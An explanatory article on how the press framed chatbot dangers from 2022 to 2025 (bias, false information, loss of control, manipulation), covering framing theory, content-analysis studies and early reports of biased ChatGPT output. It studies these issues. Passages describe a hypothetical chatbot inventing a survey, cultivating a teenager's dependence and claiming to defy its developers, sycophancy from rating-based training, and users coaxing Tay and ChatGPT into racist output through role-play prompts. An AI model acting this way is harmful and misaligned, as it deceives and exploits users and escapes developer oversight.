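# How public framings of chatbot dangers shifted from 2022 to 2025

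## Chatbots, framing and the main events of 2022 to 2025

A chatbot is a program that answers people in written or spoken conversation. The chatbots that became household products after November 2022, starting with ChatGPT, run on large language models, which companies train on very large amounts of text to predict and so produce language. Over the next three years, journalists, pollsters, lawmakers and the companies themselves described the danger of these products in four main ways: as biased or offensive output, false information, a step towards human extinction or loss of control, and manipulation or emotional harm of users.

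These framings overlapped, though some were more prominent than others in a given year. Newspapers were writing about biased algorithms and uncontrollable machines years before ChatGPT existed.

### One product, four descriptions

A large language model calculates which word (or piece of a word) is likely to come next in a text, adds one, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Nick Diakopoulos, who teaches communication and computer science at Northwestern University, described this as "walking down the line statistically" in the Columbia Journalism Review article *How the media is covering ChatGPT*. His description fits only the first stage of training. After that stage alone, a model may well continue a question with another question. Companies therefore train it further, on example conversations and people's ratings of its answers, until it responds more or less as an assistant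 would.

Both training stages can cause problems. A model that imitates its training text can reproduce the prejudices of the people who wrote it. Likely next words don't always make a true statement, so a chatbot can state something false as confidently as something correct, which is usually called hallucination. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings can push a chatbot towards sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. In a long and intimate conversation, sycophancy starts to look like manipulation.

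The fear that AI could become uncontrollable starts from how models are built. Engineers train a model rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they find out what it does by testing it afterwards. People with this fear expect the gap between building a model and understanding it to become more dangerous as models become more capable.

All four accounts can be true of the same product at the same time, and the one an audience gets depends on what the writer or speaker chooses to emphasise.

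### Framing and its four parts

Most researchers in this area cite the definition of framing in *Framing* (Entman, 1993), an article by the communication scholar Robert Entman. He defines framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient, or noticeable, in a way that promotes a particular view of it. A full frame has four parts: a problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. Entman's example was American foreign news during the cold war, which identified a civil war abroad as the problem, blamed communist rebels for it, condemned their atheistic aggression, and offered American support for the other side as the remedy. A text need not contain all four parts, and many sentences contain none.

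A hypothetical case shows how this works for chatbots. A seventeen-year-old girl asks a chatbot whether she should study engineering. It answers that girls are usually happier in nursing and that a university survey proves this, though no such survey exists. It also says that it understands her better than her parents do, so she should bring decisions like this to it first. Finally, it says that its developers have forbidden it to talk this way but cannot stop it. Four journalists could write up this answer as follows.

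| Framing | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias | A girl gets worse advice than a boy would | Stereotypes in the training text, and a developer who did not check for them | Discrimination | Tests that compare answers across groups; anti-discrimination law |
| False information | A reader believes in a survey that does not exist | A system that produces plausible words without checking them | Carelessness with the truth | Links to sources, warnings, liability for false statements |
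| Manipulation | A teenager begins to depend on a program | A product whose maker profits from long conversations | Exploitation of a vulnerable user | Age limits, reminders to take breaks, rules against posing as a confidant |
| Loss of control | A system disregards its developers' instructions | Companies building what they cannot steer | Recklessness towards everyone | Safety tests before release, licences, a pause in development |

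For the most part, these remedies cannot replace one another. A developer could remove all gender bias without fixing the invented survey. An age limit would protect this girl but not a lonely man of forty. A pause on stronger models would leave the existing chatbot on sale, unchanged. Testing before release could in principle catch all four faults, but someone would still have to decide what to test for.

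The journalists might also disagree about the facts. The loss-of-control story depends heavily on the last remark in the answer, and a sceptic would reply that a program trained on decades of science fiction can produce a defiant sentence without any intent to defy anyone.

Entman stressed that what a frame leaves out matters as much as what it includes. His evidence was an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the certain option was described as "200 people will be saved", 72 percent chose it, compared with 22 percent when it was described as 400 deaths. News readers are in a less controlled setting than those subjects, since they meet several frames in a week and bring their own opinions, so Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that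 it influenced anyone's thinking.

### Agenda-setting and content analysis

Agenda-setting is the effect by which heavy news coverage makes an issue seem important to the public or to politicians. *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) distinguishes it from framing because prominence may affect which topics people think about, while framing may affect how they judge them. A month of front-page stories about chatbots could make them seem a pressing issue whatever the stories focused on. Whether readers worried about pupils cheating or about human extinction would depend more on the framing.

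To test either kind of claim, researchers first need to know what the coverage contained. Their main tool is content analysis, in which people or software systematically code texts to count what is in them. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) used human coders in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*. They searched five large American newspapers from January 2009 to September 2018 for the phrase "artificial intelligence", found 2,485 articles, and sampled 399 in proportion to each year's and each newspaper's share. Three graduate students recorded each article's topics, risks, benefits, sources and overall tone. In a test on 40 articles beforehand, agreement between the coders averaged 0.8, where 1 would be perfect.

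Nguyen and Hekman used software to sort 3,098 articles from The New York Times, The Guardian and the technology outlets Wired and Gizmodo into 14 groups by their characteristic words. They also used it to search the articles for a list of terms linked to particular risks. Two researchers then coded 210 of the articles themselves, and their coding matched the software's grouping in 90 percent of cases.

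Software can analyze far more text, but the word groups it finds may not be frames. One of the 14 groups has "car", "driving" and "vehicle" among its top words. These identify a subject, but hardly a frame in Entman's sense, which would include a culprit and a remedy. Chuan and colleagues separated topics from frames, but the frames they coded were distinctions such as whether an article dealt with individuals or with society as a whole. Entman had made a related criticism in 1993 of coders who "tote up" positive and negative messages without asking which ones readers would notice. So most counts of "frames" in this literature are counts of topics, tones or named risks, and they are useful if read that way.

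### Newspapers on AI before ChatGPT

News coverage of AI had been growing for years. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, examined The New York Times from 1986 to 2016 and found that coverage rose steeply from late 2009. In Nguyen and Hekman's four outlets, the number of articles nearly quadrupled between 2010 and 2015, then peaked in 2018. Crépel and Cardon (2022), in *Robots vs algorithmes*, collected 29,342 articles from 47 American and British news outlets and found a 163 percent increase between 2015 and 2019. The number of articles about art, culture, the economy and technology in general stayed fairly level in the same outlets, so the growth did not simply reflect newspapers publishing more.

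Most of this coverage was positive. Fast and Horvitz paid online workers to rate paragraphs about AI and found two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) summarises an earlier study by Garvey and Maskal, which found mostly positive reporting from 1956 to 2018 across a range of news organisations. The margin was much smaller in the sample that Chuan and colleagues coded, where 52.9 percent of articles mentioned a benefit and 47.6 percent a risk. Nguyen and Hekman, whose data run to May 2021, found that the tone grew more critical over time. The studies measured different things in different outlets, but together they suggest that coverage was mostly positive but grew more critical towards the end.

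Business coverage explains much of the positive tone. Business was the main topic of 35.1 percent of the articles in the study by Chuan and colleagues and appeared in two thirds of them, and articles that mentioned only benefits were disproportionately business stories. Reporters also cited people from companies more than any other type of source. The British press was similar. Over eight months of reporting in six outlets, nearly 60 percent of articles dealt with new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). A third relied on industry sources, six times as many as relied on government.

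Much of the reporting may have had no clear frame. *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), a study from a Georgetown University think tank, searched 125,567 American articles that mentioned AI between 2012 and 2020 for four frames, which presented AI as an international or commercial race, killer robots, a gold rush or the end of work. Only 2.6 percent used any of them. That figure is probably low, because the search looked for set phrases and left out bias, which the researchers listed as a candidate for later work. By contrast, the 25 scholars interviewed in the summer of 2020 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) felt that the dominant stories swung between threat and miracle cure. But they had films, fiction and corporate marketing in mind as well as news, and dramatic stories are presumably easier to remember than a funding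 announcement.

Attention to ethics came late but grew quickly. In Chuan and colleagues' sample, the share of articles touching on ethics rose from 8.1 percent in 2017 to 26.8 percent in 2018, though often only in passing, in the introduction or last paragraph. Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević (2020), in *AI in the headlines*, looked only at articles about the ethics of AI and found 254 published between 2014 and October 2018, just over half of them in 2018. They judged 173 to be balanced or neutral, 55 critical and 26 enthusiastic. The most common issue was prejudice, meaning algorithms that treat some groups worse than others, followed closely by privacy.

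Bias also ranked first in Nguyen and Hekman's study. Over half of the articles they examined mentioned at least one of four risks: data bias, surveillance, cyber-crime or cyber-war, and "information disorder". Information disorder, their term for false reports, bots and deepfakes (realistic images, recordings or videos made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen), ranked last. According to an abstract published by Neuroscience News, a study of 7,840 American articles found that liberal-leaning outlets were more averse to AI than conservative-leaning ones, largely because they worried more about AI magnifying social bias. Coverage of AI became more negative after the death of George Floyd in May 2020.

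Fear of losing control of AI was a smaller but established theme. Fast and Horvitz counted only 231 mentions of it in thirty years, but its share of AI articles had more than tripled since the 1980s. Imbrie and colleagues found that talk of killer robots peaked in 2015 and had fallen to 0.2 percent of AI articles by 2020. Chuan and colleagues found that newspapers discussed threats to human existence more vaguely than job losses, privacy or misuse.

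Crépel and Cardon found two vocabularies in the articles they classed as critical. The vocabulary for algorithms already in daily use dealt with discrimination, surveillance and censorship, while the one for robots and autonomous machines was closer to prophecy. The later dispute over whether to worry about present harms or future catastrophe therefore used vocabularies that existed before any chatbot became famous.

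Emotional dependence is harder to trace in these years. Fast and Horvitz, Chuan and colleagues, and Nguyen and Hekman all drew up lists of risks to look for, but none of the lists included attachment to a conversational program, so their counts cannot show how often newspapers raised it.

### Timeline, 2022 to 2025

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT to the public.
- 16 February 2023: The New York Times publishes a columnist's unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot.
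- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- 30 October 2023: US President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- 21 January 2024: Voters in New Hampshire receive automated calls in an imitation of Biden's voice.
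- 22 February 2024: Google suspends image generation of people in its Gemini chatbot.
- 1 August 2024: The European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- 29 September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models.
- 22 October 2024: Megan Garcia sues the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son.
- 29 April 2025: OpenAI announces that it is withdrawing a ChatGPT update because of sycophancy.
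- 26 August 2025: Matthew and Maria Raine sue OpenAI over the suicide of their sixteen-year-old son.
- 13 October 2025: Newsom signs SB 243, a California law on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support.

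## What studies of news coverage measured and found

After ChatGPT made AI a regular news subject, researchers in several countries measured how the coverage changed. Those who counted articles found a steep rise. Researchers disagree about whether the tone became more negative, largely because they collected different articles and scored different parts of them.

### How researchers count danger in the news

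The simplest method is to have software count the terms on a researcher's list. Many tone scores are also word counts. A dictionary labels words as positive, negative, fearful or trusting, and an article's score depends on how many of its words carry each label. Anyone can repeat such a count, but it ignores who does what to whom, so "AI catches fraudsters" and "fraudsters use AI" would score much the same. Bucchi, Neira-Mellado and colleagues (2026), in *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press*, ran into this problem when articles about medical uses of AI registered a fair amount of anger and disgust, which the researchers attributed to the names of degenerative diseases.

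Even researchers who use subtler methods usually collect their articles by searching for keywords, so the choice of keywords affects their results. For *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, a master's thesis from Vienna, Paluch (2026) searched for the exact phrase "artificial intelligence". Paluch points out that reporters may have switched to "ChatGPT" or "generative AI" in later years, so this search could miss more of the recent coverage than of the older coverage.

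Topic modelling needs no list of terms for the analysis itself. The software treats each article as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together, and adjusts both until they fit the texts. Researchers then name each topic after reading its most typical words and a few of its articles. A single topic can include stories on very different subjects. The largest one that Bucchi and colleagues found after ChatGPT's launch, which they named "Generative AI & Epistemological Uncertainty", includes stories about possible extraterrestrial life, predictions of giant earthquakes, and bans on ChatGPT by Italy and Samsung.

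Semantic-frame annotation works on single sentences. A semantic frame is a schematic description of a type of situation and the roles in it, which is different from a frame in Entman's sense. Linguists have catalogued hundreds of semantic frames in a database called FrameNet. In the sentence "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the word "warning" evokes the Warning frame, in which the artists are the speaker and the use of the images is the topic. Trained software can label thousands of sentences this way, so a researcher can check whether AI is what people are warning about or is only mentioned nearby.

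Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) used this method in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* and described its limits. To save computing time, they annotated only sentences that named AI or ChatGPT, so they missed those that used only "it". The software also made mistakes, such as treating "AI programs" as research programmes when the writer meant computer programs.

The newest method is to give a large language model an article and a set of definitions, then ask it for a label. The model can recognise paraphrases and consider the whole article. Its errors are hard to spot across many articles, so researchers compare a sample of its labels with their own and usually report an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model applies a label wrongly or misses a case.

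*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o in three steps. The model identified articles that mentioned any effect of AI (F1 of 0.82), summarised the negative effects (correctly in 48 of 50 articles that the researchers checked), and assigned each effect to one of seven risk categories (F1 of 0.90). Errors in one step carry over into the next, so the classification cannot take into account a detail that the summary left out.

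### The year around ChatGPT's launch

Ryazanov and colleagues compared news coverage of AI in the six months before 30 November 2022 with coverage in the six months after. Roe and Perkins had already studied British coverage from early 2023, but they read only headlines and had no earlier period for comparison. Ryazanov and colleagues wanted to study what ordinary readers saw, so they started from a list of the 25 most visited English-language news sites and dropped those that required a subscription, including The New York Times and The Washington Post. Of the 18 that remained, eight were American, five British and five Indian. After removing duplicates and pages that mentioned AI only outside the article text, they had 5,846 articles with 49,120 sentences about AI.

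The average number of articles a month rose from 132 to 842, an increase of about 6.4 times. This does not match the tenfold increase reported in the paper's abstract.

To measure talk of danger, the researchers chose 19 semantic frames related to risk and neighbouring subjects such as crime, weapons and deception. The share of articles containing at least one of these frames rose from 37.7 percent before the launch to 44.8 percent afterwards. The danger frames' share of all frames the software found rose from 1.76 to 2.19 percent. Warning, whose share tripled, and Risky_situation, whose share nearly doubled, account for about four fifths of that increase. The shares of the frames for killing, weapons and catastrophe did not change significantly. Frames for statements and for people in leading positions also became more common, which is consistent with reporters quoting executives, officials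 and experts.

A sentence with a danger frame can present AI as the threat or as the protection, so two of the researchers judged AI's role in 200 random sentences with danger frames from each period. The first coder, a computer scientist, judged AI to be the source of danger in 35 percent of sentences before the launch and 64 percent after. The second, a social scientist, found a rise from 31 to 67.5 percent. They agreed on about four sentences in five. The share of sentences in which AI helped against a danger fell from 56 to 35 percent in the first coder's judgment and from 58 to 29 percent in the second's.

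The coders also recorded what kind of danger each sentence described. The table gives the number of sentences out of 200.

| AI as a source of danger | First coder, before | First coder, after | Second coder, before | Second coder, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unspecified or broad dangers | 26 | 56 | 32 | 61 |
| Extinction or danger to humanity | 23 | 33 | 21 | 35 |
| Crime and cheating | 9 | 17 | 4 | 16 |
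| Risks to jobs | 6 | 11 | 5 | 16 |
| Specific reported cases | 6 | 11 | 0 | 7 |
| All | 70 | 128 | 62 | 135 |

Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the rise to concrete abuses such as fraud and to unspecified threats, but their counts support the second explanation more strongly. Unspecified threats made up about half of the increase in the first coder's count and 40 percent in the second's. Mentions of crime and cheating grew quickly from a low base, but extinction added slightly more sentences in both coders' counts. Extinction's share of the sentences that presented AI as dangerous still fell from about a third to about a quarter. The share of articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system as capable as people across a wide range of tasks, stayed at about 1.9 percent.

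It is hard to tell how much of this ChatGPT caused, and the researchers do not claim to show causation. The later period also includes the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI training. The mix of websites changed too. Only about 1 percent of the Fox News articles came from the first six months, and coverage on the five Indian sites grew about tenfold. If the sites that took up the subject late were more alarmist than the others, the average would have shifted even if no site changed its approach. The researchers also found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages and so exaggerate the growth in volume.

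### More articles, or more danger in each?

The number of articles and the share that mention danger can both increase the amount of alarming news, but they do so in different ways. With the monthly averages from Ryazanov and colleagues, the calculation is short:

- Before the launch: 132 articles × 0.377 = about 50 articles a month with a danger frame.
- After the launch: 842 articles × 0.448 = about 377 articles a month with a danger frame.

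That is a 7.6-fold rise, the product of a 6.4-fold rise in volume and a 1.2-fold rise in share. If the share had stayed at 37.7 percent, there would still have been about 317 such articles a month. Most of the increase in alarm therefore came from outlets writing more about AI in general.

Different readers would have noticed different things. For someone who read only articles about AI, the chance that the next one mentioned danger rose from about 38 to 45 percent. Someone who read the news at random would have come across such articles more than seven times as often. In the terms used earlier, the growth in volume belongs to agenda-setting and the change in share to framing. (Whether either of them changed readers' opinions is a separate question.)

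The figure of 1.2 probably understates the change in framing, because it includes articles that present AI as the remedy as well as those that present it as the threat. Among the hand-coded sentences, the share presenting AI as the threat roughly doubled. Multiplying the two changes is crude, since one is based on articles and the other on sentences, but it suggests that the share of AI coverage presenting AI as dangerous rose two- to threefold. That would still be much less than the growth in volume.

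Ryazanov and colleagues looked for sentences that describe AI as thinking, speaking or otherwise acting like a person. The number of these sentences rose from 190 to 1,011, but their share fell from 3.22 to 2.33 percent. Before ChatGPT, more than a fifth of them repeated a single news cliché, in which AI "thinks" a celebrity will look a certain way at sixty. Phrases like "AI said" became markedly more common.

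### Which dangers the articles described

Unlike Ryazanov and colleagues, Allaham and colleagues had separate categories for bias and false information. Their study comes closest to covering all four framings in one set of articles. They searched a global news database for 40 terms, including "chatbot" and "predictive policing", in articles published by English-language outlets from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Their software could retrieve only 31,252 of the 178,172 articles they wanted because the others had disappeared or required a subscription or registration. GPT-4o found negative effects of AI in 12,385 of the retrieved articles.

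The categories come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. The table shows what percentage of the 12,385 articles mentioned each category. An article can appear in several rows.

| Risk category | All | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 36.1 | 37.4 | 36.8 | 28.9 | 34.6 | 25.2 | 44.7 |
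| Malicious actors and misuse | 33.1 | 31.1 | 38.0 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 35.0 | 32.5 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.1 | 20.2 | 21.2 | 15.5 | 20.5 | 25.9 | 24.3 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 19.1 | 20.1 | 18.9 | 14.8 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 18.4 |
| Misinformation | 19.0 | 19.5 | 18.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 15.4 | 18.9 |
| Privacy and security | 14.9 | 14.4 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 16.6 | 18.8 | 15.0 |
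| Human-computer interaction | 9.3 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

The largest category fits none of the four framings. It covers lost jobs, inequality, the concentration of power, weak regulation and the energy use of data centres. The other categories match the framings only loosely. Bias falls mostly under discrimination and toxicity. False information is split between misinformation, which the repository defines as inadvertent, and misuse, which includes deliberate propaganda. The safety category includes loss of control, but also ordinary unreliability and systems that nobody can explain.

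Manipulation and emotional harm belong mainly under the human-computer interaction category, which covers over-reliance, emotional dependence and loss of autonomy. This category came last overall and in every country. Its 1,150 articles make up less than 4 percent of the 31,252 that the researchers retrieved, but this is weak evidence that newspapers ignored the subject, because GPT-4o was least accurate in this category (F1 of 0.76). GPT-4o also had to choose one category for each effect, and the repository's definition of toxic content includes harmful advice and encouragement to act on it, so a chatbot that urged a user towards self-harm could easily be classified under toxicity. The sample also ends in October 2024, the month in which Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, so it contains very little of the coverage that followed.

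An earlier study by the same team, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covered 27 countries over the same period and used different categories, which gave a different ranking. "Cognitive risks", which included mental and emotional effects, over-reliance and the loss of human qualities such as creativity, ranked third of six and appeared in 14.2 percent of 16,312 articles. Existential risks were a separate category and appeared in 7.2 percent. But GPT-4o did much worse with these categories, with an average F1 score of 0.60, and the researchers reported only the six of the 12 categories that the model recognised most reliably.

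Both studies pool coverage from January 2022 to October 2024, so they show which dangers the press wrote about most, but not whether talk of extinction peaked in 2023 or talk of misinformation grew as elections approached.

### Differences between countries and between political camps

Misuse was the most common category of harm in coverage from the UK, India, Australia and Israel, while socioeconomic harm was the most common in the United States and South Africa. Privacy was the only category in which the countries did not differ significantly. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the high figure for socioeconomic harm in South Africa may reflect the importance of social justice in public life there. The samples are too thin to be confident of that, and a difference between countries may well reflect the editorial choices of a single outlet. The Daily Maverick published 72 percent of the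 206 South African articles, and The Jerusalem Post published 71 percent of the 266 Israeli ones.

The researchers grouped 69 US outlets by their political ratings on the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The outlets rated right-wing differed from all the others.

| Share of articles mentioning the risk (%) | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 36.2 | 43.1 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 24.9 | 36.1 |
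| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 36.7 | 25.7 |
| Misinformation | 21.6 | 20.8 |

Centre-right outlets such as Forbes and Fortune differed from right-wing ones and mentioned socioeconomic harm more often than any other group, in 40.2 percent of their articles. The right-wing group was small, at about 6 percent of the American sample, and consisted largely of opinionated sites such as Hot Air and NewsBusters, so its figures are weak evidence about conservative newspapers or television.

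Right-wing outlets wrote most about discrimination, although the study of 7,840 American articles described earlier found that liberal-leaning outlets worried more about AI magnifying social bias. The difference arises because the two sides described different victims, and one category can include stories with opposite culprits and remedies. Right-wing articles described chatbots that favoured the left and a Google image generator that drew America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing articles described mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour and the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a facial recognition error. Coverage of misuse divided along similar lines. Right-wing outlets wrote about governments that wanted to make AI "woke", and left-wing outlets wrote about AI that spread far-right conspiracy theories.

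Left-wing and right-wing outlets also differed in the less partisan categories. On safety, left-wing outlets tended to focus on systems that worked badly, and right-wing outlets on systems powerful enough to cause mass harm or extinction. In the 27-country study, 9.1 percent of articles from right-wing outlets mentioned existential risks, compared with 6.8 percent from left-wing ones. On human-computer interaction, left-wing outlets wrote about doctors who accepted a program's output without enough scrutiny, while right-wing outlets wrote more about loneliness and the loss of human connection. These descriptions rest on examples the researchers selected, so they indicate a difference in emphasis but don't measure it.

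### How positive or negative the coverage was

Critics disagree about whether AI news is too negative or too uncritical. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* takes the second view in its title, but reports that many technologists privately describe the coverage as relentlessly negative and obsessed with killer robots.

The largest study supports the view that coverage was mostly positive. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a joint publication of the European Commission and the European Parliament, Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues (2025) analysed 293,729 articles from mainstream media worldwide between January 2022 and July 2025. Positive articles outnumbered neutral and negative ones throughout, and fewer than 30 percent were negative. The researchers also used software to look for 14 broad frames, such as morality, security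 and quality of life, and found that outlets most often framed generative AI in terms of economics and policy.

The same study tracked the volume of coverage for longer than the others. Coverage stayed below 1,000 articles a month in 2022, had grown twelvefold by June 2023, and peaked in January 2024. By March 2025 it had nearly halved. Changes in vocabulary may explain part of both the rise and the fall, since the researchers searched mainly for "generative AI" and similar terms. Few reporters used that phrase before ChatGPT, and some may have later replaced it with "AI" or product names.

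Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues separately examined 4,813 articles from sites that fact-checkers or the EU's diplomatic service had linked to disinformation. Most scored as neutral, and the rest were split almost evenly between positive and negative. The most common frame was security and defence. Some articles predicted a near-magical solution to every social problem, and others predicted an "Apocalypse".

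Bucchi and colleagues found that news coverage of AI in Chile became more optimistic. They collected 1,466 articles with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the headline, published on six news sites between 2000 and October 2024. Before 2023, the three largest topics were AI's challenge to human identity and creativity, the need for new laws, and the replacement of workers. From 2023 on, the largest were uncertainty about generative AI, faster medical research, and unquestioned progress. Fear, which had been prominent in the topics about law and work, faded. The topic of unquestioned progress had the highest level of trust of any topic in either period.

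The word "optimism" needs some qualification, though. The largest topic after the launch was the gloomy one, which scored higher than the others on sadness and anger and lower on joy and trust. That topic and the medical one made up 77 percent of the articles, so the topic of unquestioned progress was fairly small. The emotion scores also come from an English word list that software translated into Spanish. The study shows most clearly that coverage narrowed and that worries about jobs and regulation became less prominent.

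Paluch predicted that US news coverage of AI would become more positive, and registered his hypotheses and methods before running the main analyses. Instead, the tone of 14,752 articles from 14 outlets became slightly more negative between 2018 and 2024. The change over the full seven years was about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much articles ordinarily differ from one another. Over the same period, language about the future became slightly more hopeful, mainly in centrist outlets.

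Paluch compared the trend in tone over the 30 days before ChatGPT's launch with the trend over the 30 days after and found no significant difference overall. However, the trend turned upwards in left-leaning and centrist outlets and downwards in right-leaning ones. The 30-day window is also short and excludes most of the alarming events of 2023.

### Why the findings on tone differ

The studies scored different texts in different ways.

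| Corpus | Search terms | What the researchers scored | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 popular free sites, May 2022 to May 2023 | "AI", "ChatGPT", "machine learning" | Sentences that name AI | AI more often a source of danger |
| Mainstream media worldwide, January 2022 to July 2025 | "Generative AI", "large language model" and similar, in the title or opening | Headlines, in English translation | Mostly positive, under 30 percent negative |
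| Six Chilean sites, 2000 to October 2024 | "Artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the headline | Emotion words in the article, by topic | More optimistic, with one large negative topic |
| 14 American outlets, 2018 to 2024 | "Artificial intelligence" as an exact phrase | Tone and future words in the article | Slightly more negative, but more hopeful about the future |

Different methods can give different but correct descriptions of the same article. For example, a newspaper might run an article with the headline "Start-up raises €40 million for AI that fights fraud" in which a police officer warns, in the tenth paragraph, that criminals are using AI to imitate people's voices. A program that scores headlines would probably rate the article as positive. Ryazanov and colleagues would count it among the articles with a danger frame, and Allaham and colleagues would record a case of misuse. A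 method based on a word list would count both positive and negative words and might well place the article near the middle of the scale.

Much of the gap between the European study and the one by Ryazanov and colleagues probably comes from their different units of analysis. A warning halfway down an article affects the results of the second study but not the first. A negative headline also doesn't necessarily present AI as a threat. Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues report that many of the negative headlines in their sample were about start-ups that had run out of money, and many of the positive ones were about start-ups that had won prizes.

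Search terms matter just as much. The European query contained neither "ChatGPT" nor "chatbot", and it covered only the title and roughly the first 300 characters after it. A report headed "Parents sue over ChatGPT's advice to their son" would have counted only if a phrase like "generative AI" appeared within those characters. Business reporting uses that phrase routinely, so the query probably favoured positive articles. The Greek version of the query included the ordinary term for artificial intelligence, which may be why one of the main story groups for May 2023 concerned the Greek authorities' use of AI to find undeclared swimming pools.

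The choice of corpus can change the result, as two studies of Chilean coverage show. Valderrama and colleagues studied four outlets from 2008 to 2023, using broader search terms than Bucchi and colleagues, and found no significant change in topics. Bucchi and colleagues attribute the difference in findings to their own focus on headlines and on a larger group of online outlets.

Some of the disagreement between studies presumably reflects real regional differences in coverage. Bucchi and colleagues argue that the Chilean press is more like the East Asian press, which emphasises innovation and shared benefits, than the North American and European press, which grew more concerned with privacy, bias and regulation. The subtitle of *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), a study of 12,924 articles from 12 sources, also refers to a "cautionary bias" in North American news.

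Classification errors are unlikely to explain the gap. In tests on news headlines, the European model caught 77 percent of the negative ones, and 86 percent of the headlines it marked as negative were negative. If it performed equally well on this material, a measured negative share of 30 percent would mean a true share of about 34 percent, so most headlines would still be positive or neutral.

### The missing comparison

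No study appears to follow bias, false information, extinction and emotional harm in one set of articles through the end of 2025. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes the body of large-scale research on how people talk about AI as still relatively small. It mentions one analysis of AI news that proposed four narratives, including existential risk and "immediate societal risks". The second would presumably group biased answers with users' emotional dependence.

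All the studies in this section have important gaps. Ryazanov and colleagues covered news only until 31 May 2023, the day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. Bucchi and colleagues stopped three days before Garcia filed her lawsuit. Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues stopped in July 2025, the month before the Raines sued OpenAI. None of the main story groups they list for the busiest months concerns extinction or emotional dependence, though the list is incomplete and their search terms would have missed many such stories. Studies of a single harm, including a review of news reports that linked chatbots to suicide and psychosis, cannot show how much attention that harm received compared with others.

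Anyone claiming that one fear replaced another in the news between 2022 and 2025 therefore has to infer the sequence from separate counts made with different search terms and definitions of danger.

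## Bias and offensive output

When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, technology reporters already saw bias as a risk, meaning that a chatbot would repeat the prejudices in its training text. Within three months, conservative writers were using the same word for nearly the opposite complaint. They thought OpenAI had tried too hard to remove those prejudices and had put its own politics in their place.

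### Tay and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

The usual precedent was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within a day, users had provoked it into posting racist and antisemitic messages, including praise of Hitler, and Microsoft took it down. Two days later, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported the company's apology. *"Not Understanding" was Tay's Vulnerability?* (Durusau, 2016) quoted Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, who blamed a "coordinated attack" by some users but took full responsibility for failing to foresee it.

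Users were mostly to blame in that story, but Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, traced the problem to training data. They argued that huge collections of internet text overrepresent dominant viewpoints and encode biases that could harm marginalised groups. They recommended spending money on choosing and documenting the text rather than "ingesting everything on the web".

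The paper also became a story about Google. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's AI ethics team, say that the company forced them out over it. According to Time, Google says that Gebru resigned and that it fired Mitchell for violating its code of conduct. By 2022, reporters could draw on a frame with all four of Entman's parts: prejudiced output, indiscriminately collected text, companies that put size before safety, and better data as the remedy.

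### The first reports on ChatGPT

Within days of ChatGPT's release, users got it to produce biased output. Bloomberg's Davey Alba reported in *OpenAI Chatbot Spits Out Biased Musings, Despite Guardrails* (2022) that the Berkeley researcher Steven Piantadosi got it to write code that classed only white or Asian men as good scientists. Another user got song lyrics saying that a woman in a lab coat was probably there to clean the floor. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that people click "thumbs down" on such answers. Piantadosi objected that this left users to fix a problem in the architecture, training data and goals.

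In *ChatGPT proves that AI still has a racism problem*, published in the left-leaning British weekly the New Statesman, Vock (2022) described asking the chatbot to write about Barack Obama as if it were a contributor to "Racism Magazine". It produced six paragraphs of racism. Vock linked this to COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending and that critics accuse of overestimating the risk for black defendants.

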